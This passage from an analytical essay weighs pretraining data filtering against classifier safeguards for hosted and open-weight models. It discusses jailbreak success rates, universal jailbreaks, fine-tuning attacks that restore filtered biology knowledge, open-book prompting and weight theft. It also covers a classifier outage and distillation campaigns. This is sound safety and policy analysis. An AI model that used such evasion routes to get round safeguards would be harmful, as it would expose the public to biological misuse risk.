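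Casper and colleagues observe that researchers who propose a defence often report that it withstands training on thousands of examples or more, but that such defences fail much sooner when other teams attack them. The same caution should apply to the results in *Deep Ignorance*, which come from its own team's attacks. *Deep Ignorance* acknowledges that other methods would probably recover more of the filtered knowledge. The team published the models, so outsiders can test them.

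Even so, a better attack would not entirely remove filtering's advantage over post-training defences. Attackers usually break those defences by finding a quick way to recover knowledge that is still in the weights. A good filter should leave much less to recover, although a clever attacker may find more efficient ways to teach the model.

### Hazardous text in the prompt

An attacker can also supply the missing information without changing the weights. To measure how well this works, O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions, each based on the abstract of a biology paper. Each question was meant to be one that an expert could answer without help and that a non-expert would find hard without the abstract but easy with it. They tested the models twice, once without the abstracts (closed-book) and once with them (open-book).

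Filtered models did well on the open-book test, much as unfiltered ones did, because the prompt supplied the facts they lacked. Adding circuit breaking to filtering helped because it disrupts how a model processes hazardous text, wherever the text comes from. Models with both protections often failed to give the right answer even when it was in the prompt.

Every defence, including that combination, failed when the researchers fine-tuned the models and then also gave them the abstracts. Anyone with the weights can do both, so this is the realistic worst case for open-weight models. Circuit breaking still adds some protection against people who download a model and use it unmodified, as most users probably do.

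The open-book test may make retrieval look more powerful than it is. Each model received a short passage that contained the answer. A real attacker has to find the right sources, judge their reliability and combine many pieces of information, and a model trained on filtered data might do all of this poorly. Casper and colleagues note that human experts search the literature in their own field better than novices do, and suggest the same may be true of models. They knew of no study that had tested this directly in large models.

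Retrieval is nevertheless a bigger gap in the defences of an open-weight model than of a hosted one, because a hosted model's developer can screen what the model retrieves and can even use retrieval to give hazardous reference material only to trusted users. Filtering an open-weight model's training data limits only what the model can contribute from memory, which would most help attackers who don't already have good sources or don't know what to look for.

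### Knowledge and propensities

Filtering has worked less well when the aim is to change how a model tends to behave. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two studies, one by Maini and colleagues and one by Li and colleagues (a different group from the makers of WMDP), that filtered toxic and other harmful text out of the training data. After safety training, the filtered models were sometimes easier to manipulate through prompts than models trained on the harmful text. Both groups speculated that a model may need to understand harmful behaviour to avoid it.

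O'Brien and colleagues attacked two of Maini's 1.7-billion-parameter models, one filtered and one unfiltered, and graded their responses to 250 harmful requests. The filtered model was only slightly more resistant to fine-tuning and was substantially more vulnerable to prompts that contained examples of compliance. Circuit breaking, by contrast, worked well on these models.

O'Brien and colleagues reconcile this with their own success by distinguishing knowledge from propensities. Knowledge consists of precise facts that come from a small share of the training documents. If a filter removes those documents, the model has no other good way to learn the facts. A propensity is a tendency, such as being rude or going along with a harmful request, and requires no particular facts. A model that has never read an insult in training still knows the language, so a few examples are enough to show it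 how to write one.

The distinction is a plausible hypothesis, and it would explain why filtering can keep a model from gaining a capability without making it less likely to attempt the task. But the models in the two sets of experiments differed in size, training and filter quality, and any of these differences could account for part of the contrast.

It also doesn't explain every failure. Drawing on a wider set of studies, Casper and colleagues find that filtering tends to work when it removes a whole field of science or engineering, and tends to fail for propensities and narrower scientific topics. Narrow topics are still knowledge, but a model may be able to reconstruct them from neighbouring subjects that the filter left in. This would fit Wei's report that Anthropic got little from removing only text directly about weapons. The quality of the filter also matters. OpenAI's filter for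 gpt-oss, for example, appears to have achieved little.

If filters work because they are broad, proponents face the problem that the filters with the best evidence behind them also remove the most legitimate knowledge. Wei reached a similar conclusion about hosted models. Publishing a model's weights doesn't reduce this loss, but it does remove the alternatives to filtering.

Casper and colleagues leave open whether filtering can work for abilities whose harmful and beneficial uses are closely tied. Their example is computer security, where attacking a system and defending it require much of the same knowledge.

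### How far the results carry

*Deep Ignorance* tested small models that could answer short questions about text but had not been trained to follow instructions, hold a conversation or work as agents. The experiments covered only biology and used harmless questions as proxies for dangerous ones. The training text was mostly English, and the classifier was trained only on English documents, so the study provides little evidence about hazardous material in other languages.

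The models were also weak for their size. On the two corrected tests, the unfiltered model scored about 43% and 36%, while Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, an older open-weight model of similar size, scored about 65% and 46%. The team stopped training once its unfiltered model passed 50% on the full set of questions, and spent the rest of its computing budget comparing filters. That was a sensible use of limited money, but it left the filter with less knowledge to keep out than it would have in a commercial model. Reflection trained Beam on about 43 times as much text as the team used.

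Nobody can yet say with confidence what happens at that scale. A larger model may infer what a filter removed, as some of Wei's readers suspect. It may also learn more from the few hazardous documents the filter misses. Casper and colleagues list both possibilities as open questions. If either effect is strong, a filter that removes 8% of documents and keeps hazardous knowledge out of a small model might still leave a fair amount of it in a large one.

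Finding out is somewhat urgent. The *Singapore Consensus* puts open-weight models 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the ability, so dangerous knowledge that appears first in hosted models may soon be available for download. Open-weight developers also have less room for error than Anthropic does, because they can't recall a model if they discover that its filter missed too much.

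## The disagreement written as a cost-benefit comparison

Wei and O'Brien disagree less about what filtering does than about how much: how often attackers get past a model's other safeguards, how much a filter still withholds from them, and how much legitimate users lose. Putting these amounts into one formula makes it easier to see which of them a verdict depends on. For a given release, the net value of filtering is roughly:

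Net value = H × q × r × k − L × (1 − s)

Everything before the minus sign is harm that filtering prevents, and everything after it is benefit that legitimate users lose. Filtering is worthwhile when the result is above zero. The formula is only an illustration, and the numbers in the table are invented.

| Quantity | Meaning | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| H | Expected harm if attackers get the capability | 100 | 100 |
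| q | Chance of getting past the other safeguards | 0.05 | 1 |
| r | Share of the capability that filtering still withholds after the attacker's best effort | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| k | Share of the capability that attackers can't get from another model | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| L | Benefit lost to legitimate users | 8 | 8 |
| s | Share of that loss that can be restored to them | 0.5 | 0 |

H and L must be measured in the same unit, which is awkward when L includes medical research that might have saved lives. The size of the unit doesn't affect the sign of the result, because doubling both H and L only doubles the result.

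*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar formula to compare the danger levels at which AI companies tighten their safeguards. It calculates expected harm as the number of attempts per year, times the chance that an attempt succeeds, times the harm from each success. It then multiplies the harm that AI adds by a number that depends on the form of release: 1 for a public API, less for restricted access, and possibly more than 1 for open weights. Its numbers are illustrative too. A single multiplier is enough to compare forms of release, but judging a filter requires separating the filter's effect (r) from that of the other safeguards (q).

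The value of q depends partly on how long attackers keep trying. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how a developer could estimate this effect for a hosted assistant. Paid attackers try to get answers to a set of harmful requests, and the developer records how long they take, adding time for banned accounts. The developer then compares that time with experts' estimates of how long a novice would try before giving up. The method covers only novices with less than $30,000, so it is of little use for estimating q when the attacker is a state.

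With open weights, q is close to 1 because, as Casper and colleagues note, users can trivially disable any safeguard outside the model. Tse and colleagues conclude from this that developers should treat an open-weight model as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a hosted one.

The value of r depends on the attacker's best effort, which can include using someone else's work. If a professional team trained the filtered knowledge back into a model and published the model, r would fall to almost zero for everyone who found it.

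### Working the example

For the hosted model:

100 × 0.05 × 0.6 × 0.8 − 8 × (1 − 0.5) = 2.4 − 4 = −1.6

For the open-weight model:

100 × 1 × 0.2 × 0.5 − 8 × (1 − 0) = 10 − 8 = +2

On these numbers, a developer should filter the open-weight model and leave the hosted one unfiltered. The hosted model has a higher s because its developer can give vetted users a fuller version. It also has a higher k, assuming the best hosted models are more capable than anything attackers can download.

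Small changes in q and r reverse both verdicts. If q for the hosted model is 0.10 instead of 0.05, filtering it is worth 4.8 − 4 = +0.8. The verdict changes at a q of about 0.083. If r for the open-weight model is 0.1 instead of 0.2, filtering it is worth 5 − 8 = −3. The verdict changes at an r of 0.16. So the hosted verdict depends on whether safeguards fail 5% or 10% of the time, and probably no one can measure their failure rate against real attackers that precisely.

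A more elaborate model of a related decision has the same weakness. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) compares four ways to release a dual-use model: controlled access, early access for defenders followed by publication, open weights with safeguards, and open weights with minimal restrictions. The comparison covers 2,048 combinations of assumptions, and each policy came out best in some of them. Controlled access came out best in 7.7% of cases when the assumptions were kept within narrow ranges and in 32.3% when the ranges were widened. These percentages, like the +2 and −1.6 above, reflect the chosen assumptions and don't measure how likely a policy is to be right.

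### Why open weights both help and hurt the case

Hosting limits what attackers can do to a model, so filtering its training data may keep a good deal of hazardous knowledge from the few who get past the other safeguards. Once the weights are public, anyone can get past those safeguards, and anyone with enough computing power and the right text can spend as long as they like trying to train the missing knowledge back into the model.

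Proponents are right that filtering is needed more once the other safeguards are gone, but it may also withhold less then. The filter therefore prevents more harm only if q rises by more than r and k fall.

In the example, the filter prevents more harm on the open-weight model (10 units) than on the hosted one (2.4 units). This order would reverse only if r fell from 0.2 to less than 0.05, but filtering the open-weight model stops being worthwhile once r falls below 0.16. Showing that a filter does more good on an open-weight model is therefore much easier than showing that it does enough good to justify the loss.

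### Four possible conclusions

The two changes that reversed the verdicts are enough to produce every possible conclusion. The table keeps all the other numbers as they were.

| | Filter withholds more from people with the weights (open-weight r = 0.2) | Filter withholds less from them (open-weight r = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| **Hosted safeguards fail less often (hosted q = 0.05)** | Filter only open-weight models | Filter neither |
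| **Hosted safeguards fail more often (hosted q = 0.10)** | Filter both | Filter only hosted models |

Someone who would filter only open-weight models has to believe that classifiers and monitoring stop nearly all attackers on hosted models, and that training the missing knowledge back into a filtered model takes real effort. They also have to believe that attackers can't easily download an equivalent unfiltered model. O'Brien's position is close to this, although he is open to filtering hosted models if specialists get a separate version.

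Weaker hosted safeguards, as in the table, or a larger H can justify filtering both models. With the other values unchanged from the original example, filtering the open-weight model is worthwhile when H is above 80, and filtering the hosted one when H is above about 167. Better ways of restoring knowledge to legitimate users could also justify filtering the hosted model. If its s rose from 0.5 to 0.75, the result would be 2.4 − 2 = +0.4. OpenAI's reported use of CBRN filters for both GPT-4o and an open-weight model is consistent with the view that both kinds of model are worth filtering.

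Filtering isn't worthwhile for either model if the loss to science, L, is large. Raising L from 8 to 12 lowers the results to −3.6 for the hosted model and −2 for the open-weight one. Wei argues that an effective filter has to remove a great deal of biology and chemistry, which implies a high L, although he applies the argument only to hosted models. A low H leads to the same conclusion. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* accepts that the benefits of openness may outweigh the added risk for models that aren't capable enough to be dangerous.

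Filtering only hosted models is a coherent position, though it is counterintuitive and neither Wei nor O'Brien argues for it. If relearning takes little effort, or if good unfiltered models are already available for download, filtering one more open-weight model achieves little. Attackers can't retrain a hosted model, however, and its developer can make up part of what vetted users lose to the filter. Starting from the original numbers, you have to change r, k or s to reach this position. Changing H alone isn't enough, because any H large enough to justify filtering the hosted model also justifies filtering the open-weight one.

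### Uncertainty about the harm

A single value for H hides how uncertain it is. Anterola and colleagues start their cyber calculation from an external estimate of about $500 billion a year in global damage without AI, with a 90% range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. For biological weapons, they found the evidence too thin to support a number.

The alternative is to ask experts. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 specialists estimated the risk that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists at troubleshooting experiments. If these estimates are right, the extra 1.2 percentage points amount to at least 1,200 expected deaths a year (0.012 × 100,000). But the estimate covers AI in general, not one developer's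 release. Most of the experts also expected AI to reach that level only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had already reached it when researchers tested it in 2025.

Laboratory evidence is also shifting. The trial by Hong and colleagues found no clear benefit from AI, which some readers attributed to the difficulty of learning hands-on skills from text. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, checked this explanation against the participants' notebooks and chat transcripts for one task, assembling pieces of DNA. The trial had recorded 56 people in the AI group as requesting the right materials, and 12 of them succeeded. But only 29 had used a combination of DNA fragments and a method that could have worked, and 41% of those 29 succeeded, about twice the rate implied by the original count. Poor advice from the models was part of the problem, and models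 from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes. A new trial could therefore point to a higher H.

A developer who cares only about the average outcome can put the average of H into the formula and ignore the spread. That is harder to defend when one possible outcome is a catastrophe or the decision can't be undone.

### Irreversible release

If the developer of an unfiltered hosted model learns that H is five times what it assumed, it can tighten the safeguards or withdraw the model. An open-weight developer can't do either once the weights are published, but it can release a filtered model first and an unfiltered one later if the danger turns out to be small. The formula leaves out the value of being able to wait and learn, which favours filtering open-weight models even when the calculated result is slightly negative. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*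 (2026) also concludes that irreversibility makes every step before an open-weight release more important. Commey includes a separate one-time cost for irreversibility.

The filter's benefit also shrinks over time, because k falls as attackers find substitutes. Commey assumes that sophisticated attackers acquire a substitute at a constant rate, 0.95 a year in his baseline. The share still without one after t years is then e^(−0.95t), or about 39% after one year and 15% after two. The rate is his assumption, but the pattern is plausible. A filter may protect for a year or two, while the published model stays in circulation.

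Small additions to risk accumulate, so a long series of releases can be unsafe even if k is low for each one. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) therefore recommends deciding first how much total risk is tolerable.

### Links between the quantities

Multiplying q by r is valid only if r describes the attackers who get past the other safeguards. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) gives the standard case for layered protection, in which two safeguards that each fail 10% of the time fail together only 1% of the time. This requires the failures to be independent, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the calculation needs correcting when they aren't.

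If a filter withholds only 0.3 of the capability, instead of 0.6, from people skilled enough to fool a classifier, it prevents 1.2 units of harm on the hosted model instead of 2.4. The link can also increase the harm the filter prevents, if attackers have to supply the missing text and this exposes them to the classifier. Suppose this lowers q from 0.05 to 0.03 and r stays at 0.6. The remaining harm is 100 × 0.8 × 0.03 × 0.4 = 0.96, compared with 4 without the filter. The filter then prevents about 3 units, which is more than 2.4 but less than its cost of 4.

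The values of k and s are also linked, because access to other models reduces both the benefit of filtering and what legitimate users lose from it. If attackers can get half the capability from another open-weight model, legitimate virologists can probably use that model too. Setting s to 0 for the open-weight release was therefore too unfavorable to filtering. With s at 0.5, filtering would be worth 10 − 4 = +6.

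### Later theft of the weights

The hosted calculation assumes that the model stays hosted. If someone steals the weights and spreads them, q rises to 1 and r probably falls to something like the open-weight value. With k still at 0.8, the filter would then prevent 100 × 1 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 16 units of harm. For a probability of theft t, the expected harm prevented is:

2.4 × (1 − t) + 16 × t

This exceeds the cost of 4 when the probability t is above about 12%. If other models have caught up by the time of the theft and k has fallen to 0.5, t has to be above about 21%. A thief who keeps the weights secret would also do less damage than this calculation assumes.

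Whether 12% is realistic depends on who is trying to steal the model. Security specialists grade AI companies on a five-level scale. Level 3 means protection against more advanced criminal groups and insiders, and level 5 means protection against a state that has made the company a priority target. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, guessed that most leading developers were around levels 2 and 3. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) sets out a design for level 5 facilities and describes the risk of theft by sophisticated adversaries as growing.

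## How well the safeguards on hosted models hold

The critics' case depends on a low q, the chance that an attacker gets past a hosted model's other safeguards. In the illustrative example, filtering became worthwhile once q passed about 0.083. Nobody has measured q directly, but Anthropic has published enough test results for its classifiers, and disclosed enough of their failures, to allow a rough estimate.

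### How Constitutional Classifiers work

Anthropic calls its classifier safeguards Constitutional Classifiers because they start from a constitution, a set of rules about which content is harmful and which is allowed. A language model uses the rules to write large numbers of example requests and answers. Anthropic varies these examples, adds a large amount of harmless text, and trains the classifiers on the result. If a new threat appears, staff can change the rules, generate new examples and retrain the classifiers.

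The original version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), had one classifier for the user's input and another for the model's output. The output classifier checked the answer as the model wrote it, so it could cut the answer off partway.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a newer version built for Claude Sonnet 4.5. (This is the same Jerry Wei who explained why Anthropic preferred classifiers to filtering.) It judges each answer together with the request that prompted it, because some harmful answers look innocent on their own. It also works in two stages. The first is a linear probe, a small calculation on the activations that the guarded model produces anyway as it writes:

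p = σ(W · ψ + b)

Here ψ is the list of activations from all the model's layers at the current token, W is a list of learned weights, and b is a learned constant. The function σ converts the result into an estimated probability that the exchange is harmful. The system averages scores over neighbouring tokens so that a single odd word doesn't trigger it.

If the probe's score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to a second-stage classifier, a fine-tuned copy of Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. The final score is 0.55 times the probe's raw score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. The probe sent about 5.5% of a month's real traffic to the second stage.

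The probe takes almost no compute to run. For a model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that it uses about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion operations for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters. The 2025 version increased compute by 23%. If the older design in the table below adds about that much, the newest one adds less than 1%.

### What the tests found

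Anthropic's classifiers cut the share of jailbreaks that succeed from 86% to 4.4%, according to Blockchain.News' *Anthropic Reports Classifiers Cut Claude Jailbreak Rate from 86% to 4.4%* (2026). The 4.4% is a rate per attempt, so it is not the same as q. If each attempt had an independent 4.4% chance, an attacker would be more likely than not to succeed at least once in 16 tries. But one answer is rarely enough to make a weapon. Anthropic expects a non-expert to need dozens of answers, so the main danger is a universal jailbreak, which works across many questions.

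Cunningham and colleagues had outside testers look for universal jailbreaks that would get a model to answer eight questions about CBRN weapons. In the table, an attack is a serious breach if it got answers to more than five of the eight questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| Design | Computation (older design = 100) | Serious breaches found | Real traffic refused |
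|---|---|---|---|
| Older design: separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier that sees the whole exchange | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, without the probe | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two stages, with the probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The savings in computation are clear, but the gain in security is less certain. If the newest design were as easy to break as the one without the probe, testers would expect about 1.7 serious breaches in 198,000 attempts, and they would find one or none almost half the time. If it were no better than the older design, they would still get a result this good about 12% of the time. The designs also guarded different models, and the questions and bounties changed over time.

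Bounty hunters found no universal jailbreak for Anthropic's newest design in an estimated 1,736 hours of trying. They had found none for the previous design either, although the think tank CNAS (2026) presents the newest result as the first time Anthropic's defences had reached zero. Expert testers outside the programme later did find universal jailbreaks for the previous design, with substantial effort and automated tools. The bounty result shows that universal jailbreaks are hard to find, but a better-equipped team may still find one for the newest design.

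Government testers are such a team, and Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* credits the two countries' AI testing bodies with finding universal jailbreaks that it then used to improve its defences. After reading the company's later disclosures, the blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, was struck by how much better UK AISI is at finding jailbreaks than Anthropic's other methods. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by FAR.AI, a UK AISI researcher also describes finding attacks on OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 and helping to fix them.

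Other evidence supports the critics' view. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that it knew of no universal jailbreak for these classifiers made public since May 2025, although more than 100 hackers a month had been looking for one, with rewards of up to $45,000 per discovery. Anthropic had planned for such jailbreaks to be available as often as one day in five.

Getting past a classifier can also make the model less useful. Cunningham and colleagues applied two attacks of the kind that had beaten the older design to Claude Opus 4 and gave it a graduate-level science test. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one attack and to 49% with the other. The difference worried the researchers because it suggests that attackers could find methods that reduce accuracy less.

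### Harmless requests that classifiers block

The 2025 version of the classifiers refused 0.38% of real traffic. Anthropic ran the newest design alongside Claude Sonnet 4.5 without letting it block anything, and it would have refused 0.05%. Both figures include requests that the classifiers were right to stop, so the share of wrongly refused requests is lower.

An average over all users is a poor measure of the effect on biologists, though, because few people ask about viruses, and those who do are much more likely to be refused. Cunningham and colleagues also found that the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the external classifiers did.

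Anthropic restricted Claude Fable 5, a more capable model, far more heavily, blocking it from answering almost all biology questions at launch. When the classifier flags a question, a weaker model, Opus 5, answers instead. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026) announced an update that reduced these switches by about 85%. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5.

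The public version of Fable 5 already withholds much of its dual-use biology from scientists, which weakens Wei's worry that a broad filter would take biology away from them. Scientists who use that version would lose less from a filter than this objection suggests. The loss would fall mainly on users with vetted access, who can get looser safeguards.

### Eleven months without a filter

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) disclosed the largest known failure of these safeguards. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers that block help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and converse with Claude models to help train them. Customers' traffic was separate. Roughly 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Only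 a tiny part of those exchanges concerned weapons.

The cause was a setting meant for internal use, which switched off both the blocking and the logging that would have recorded suspicious exchanges for review. Anthropic had been sending identical test prompts to its customer platforms to check that the classifiers worked the same way on each, but it had not thought of the contractor platforms as a source of risk.

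Few other protections remained. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, but many of these vendors could not have screened out even the less sophisticated attackers Anthropic plans for. Anthropic acknowledged that such an attacker could probably have been hired. The models' own refusal training presumably still worked, and Anthropic had the transcripts.

Anthropic could search those transcripts afterwards. It had Claude Sonnet 5 check everything the contractors had written, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate safety testing. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 randomly chosen safety tests. They found a handful of conversations with possible dual uses but no clearly concerning misuse.

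This is fairly reassuring about the outage itself, although a careful attacker might also have evaded the search. It is less reassuring about the safeguards in general. In February 2026, while the classifiers were still off, Anthropic wrote that it expected such failures to be rare. It now thinks other similar gaps are more likely than it had assumed, and has raised its estimate of the risk its models posed in February from "very low" to "low".

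In another, smaller incident, a few contractors exploited a flaw to get an API key, a code that gives software access to a model. The Next Web reports that for about two weeks the key gave access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, with no biological classifiers running. Anthropic closed the gap within 90 minutes of learning about it from an outside tip. An attacker in either situation would not have needed a jailbreak, so even a perfect score on jailbreak tests would not have ruled out either incident.

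### The case for filtering a hosted model too

Filtering the training data would have limited the model's knowledge of hazardous subjects in all 133 million exchanges during the outage, whatever the settings. A contractor could still have pasted in hazardous text. Anthropic found no clear misuse, so a filter would probably have made no difference on this occasion, but it would have reduced the risk from a gap that nobody knew about.

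An outage is also the kind of failure that layered protection handles best. An attacker skilled enough to fool a classifier may also get around a data filter, but a wrong setting gives everyone on the platform access to the unprotected model. That includes people who don't know where to find a good source of hazardous information, and filtering hinders them most.

The critics can reply that a developer can update a classifier within days, but not a filter. But Anthropic admitted in February 2026 that the jailbreaks it learned about privately had taken longer to fix than it had hoped. Rewriting the rules for Fable 5 and retraining its classifier took several weeks, although that was a careful, non-urgent revision to reduce false alarms, made with advice from outside experts.

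Several weeks is still much faster than a new pretraining run, and if a filter misses something important, the gap lasts for the life of the model. This is a good reason not to rely on a filter as the main defence. It is a weaker reason not to have one as a backup, because the same permanence means nobody can switch the filter off by mistake.

Anthropic has already filtered some training data to make a model less dangerous. In the same February report, it wrote that Claude Opus 4.6's abilities were "somewhat hampered by our deliberate removal of some training data". Wei's account had left open whether Anthropic filtered the data for its released models, and it did so for at least this one. Anthropic didn't say in that report how much text it removed or how large the effect was. Wei's objection may therefore be best understood as applying to broad filters, and to relying on any filter to keep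 a model below a danger threshold.

### How a hosted model can come to resemble an open one

Customers who fine-tune a hosted model gain some influence over its weights. Anthropic screens the training data customers supply and runs automated tests to check that the customised model still refuses harmful requests. It lists these measures among its baseline protections for less capable models, but switches them off in a few cases it considers especially low-risk.

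Filtering could make this kind of screening much easier. A reviewer might overlook the few examples needed to remove refusals, but would find it hard to miss a customer uploading 300 million tokens of virology text, the amount O'Brien and colleagues used in their longest attack.

Theft of a model's weights is a more complete loss of control. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), the company's security does not aim to stop sophisticated insiders or the most capable state attackers, and the company believes no leading developer can yet do so. Its measures include limiting how fast data can leave its systems and requiring two people to approve access to the weights. Anthropic also expects the incentive to steal weights to grow as it blocks easier ways to access its models' abilities.

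If someone stole a hosted model's weights, the model would still lack the knowledge that filtering had kept out, at least at first. But Anthropic thinks a sophisticated attacker with the weights could plausibly undo its data removal through fine-tuning, and the attackers most able to steal the weights are also most able to do that. Filtering is more useful if the thief leaks the model and less skilled people use it. Anthropic considers a widely available stolen copy unlikely, since the thief would have to distribute it without Anthropic noticing and getting it shut down.

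Competitors can copy some of a model's abilities without access to its weights. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes distillation as training a second model on the first one's outputs so that it learns the first one's knowledge and skills. Many developers legitimately distill their own models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* alleges that rival labs distilled Claude without permission through networks of fraudulent accounts, one of which ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. According to PromptRiskDB's *Model Distillation Campaigns Targeting Anthropic Claude*, Anthropic accuses three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of sending about 16 million queries from some 24,000 accounts.

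Anthropic has tried to make its outputs less useful for training other models. Fable 5 shows users a summary of its reasoning, and a smaller model paraphrases much of the text Fable 5 writes between tool calls. To test the effect, Anthropic fine-tuned other models on its own transcripts. ai.rud.is reports that the changes clearly reduced those models' gains in coding and hacking, but that results in biology were mixed. Anthropic calls these defences "not yet highly robust" against attempts to get around them.

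Filtering the original model's training data would help less against distillation than against theft. A distilled model learns from the original's answers, and the classifiers already block most of the hazardous ones. It mainly gains general skills, such as coding and reasoning, which filtering leaves in place, and its makers may have pretrained it on unfiltered text. The bigger concern with distillation is that it helps other models catch up. If one of those models has open weights or weak safeguards, filtering Claude's training data achieves less.

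### A rough range for q

The jailbreak tests give a starting point. Testers found one serious breach of the newest design in about 1,736 hours. If breaches turn up at that rate, the chance of finding one in t hours is:

1 − e^(−t/1736)

The estimated chance of a breach is about 2% for someone who tries for 40 hours and about 21% for someone who tries for 400. These estimates are very uncertain because they rest on a single breach. The 95% confidence interval for the 40-hour figure runs from less than 0.1% to about 12%.

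These numbers are probably too high for a novice, because the testers included experienced hackers who had permission to attack, while a real attacker risks a ban. The numbers are probably too low for an expert team with automated tools, since a team like that has broken similar defences before. They also leave out misconfigured platforms, stolen keys, dishonest customers with vetted access, and theft of the weights.

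Account monitoring should lower q, but its effect is even harder to measure. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) covers misuse that the company disrupted over about eight months, including biological misuse. Some of this misuse was research that could have led to biological weapons, according to WDBO's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (2026). These cases show that Anthropic catches some attempts, but not how many it misses. By February, Anthropic had given less priority to searching past conversations for jailbreaks because the results were hard to act on. By August, it was moving towards keeping 30 days of data from its most capable models because some attacks are visible only across many requests.

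For a developer with defences like Anthropic's, a q of roughly 0.02 to 0.2 seems reasonable, averaged over people who make a serious attempt. The low end fits if most of them are novices who give up within a week or so, and the high end if many are patient or skilled. This range is a judgment based on little data. It includes 0.083, the value at which the example's verdict changed, so the evidence neither establishes nor refutes the critics' premise that the other safeguards are enough.

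For a hosted model protected mainly by refusal training, q is much higher, perhaps 0.5 to nearly 1. In Anthropic's tests, 86% of jailbreaks succeeded when the model had no classifiers, and Anthropic notes that many universal jailbreaks that get past ordinary refusals are easy to find online. Few developers have published comparable tests. Anthropic also notes that the industry has no agreed scale for how severe a jailbreak is, so it would be hard to rank developers even if more of them published tests.

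Wei's argument therefore doesn't apply to developers whose hosted models have weak safeguards. If those models are capable enough to be dangerous, their developers may gain more from filtering than open-weight developers do. Attackers can get past the models' other protections almost as easily as those of a downloaded model, but they can't retrain the weights to restore the missing knowledge.

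## What filtering still withholds from someone who has the weights

Anyone who downloads a filtered model can train the missing knowledge back in, so the case for filtering open-weight models depends on how hard that is. The illustrative formula represents this difficulty with r, the share of the capability that the filter still withholds after the attacker's best effort. Filtering the open-weight model stopped being worthwhile once r fell below 0.16. Three sets of experiments from 2026 measured the effort directly, and in all of them the computing was cheap.

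### How researchers measure relearning cost

Researchers train two models of the same size, one on all the data and one on filtered data. They then fine-tune the filtered model on text about the missing subject and record how much training it needs to match the unfiltered one. They try several learning rates and report the fastest, because a real attacker would also look for the fastest.

Most of these studies judge "as well as" by loss, the model's average prediction error on text it has not seen:

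loss = −(1/T) × Σ log p(correct token)

Here T is the number of tokens in the test text, and p is the probability the model gave to each correct token. Loss is measured in nats, and lower is better. Loss is a useful measure even for small models that can barely answer questions. But a model can lower its loss on medical articles by picking up their vocabulary and style before it learns much medicine, so the unfiltered model's loss is probably easier to match than its useful knowledge.

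### Filtering documents or single tokens

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Neil Rathi and Alec Radford used medicine as a harmless stand-in for weapons knowledge and tried to leave biology intact, in models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. One filter removed every document that a classifier labelled medical. The other removed individual tokens, because medical text is scattered across the web. Only about 23% of documents had no medical tokens, and about half the tokens in the "medical" documents were not medical. The token filter replaced each medical token with a blank placeholder, which the model was not trained to predict.

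The largest token-filtered model predicted medical articles only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. The largest document-filtered model did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one thirtieth. Both gaps widened as the models grew. A chatbot trained with a milder token filter, which let it read medical tokens without learning to predict them, gave bullying and social media as causes of botulism.

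These gaps shrank quickly under attack. Rathi and Radford fine-tuned each model on medical papers and compared the filtered models with one treated with Li and colleagues' unlearning method. At 1.8 billion parameters, the document-filtered model needed only 1.5 times as many tokens as the model treated with unlearning to match the unfiltered model, while the token-filtered model needed 13 times as many.

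The result for document filtering is much weaker than in *Deep Ignorance*, where filtering withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as other defences. The two studies differ in subject, model size and filter, but their different measures are probably part of the reason. *Deep Ignorance* tested whether models could answer questions, an ability that is harder to recover than general familiarity with medical prose.

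### Protein models

Protein language models learn from sequences of amino acids instead of words. Biologists use them for tasks such as predicting how a mutation will affect a protein. Developers usually release the weights. In October 2026, a team that included researchers from the UK AI Security Institute published *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, which covers five model sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters.

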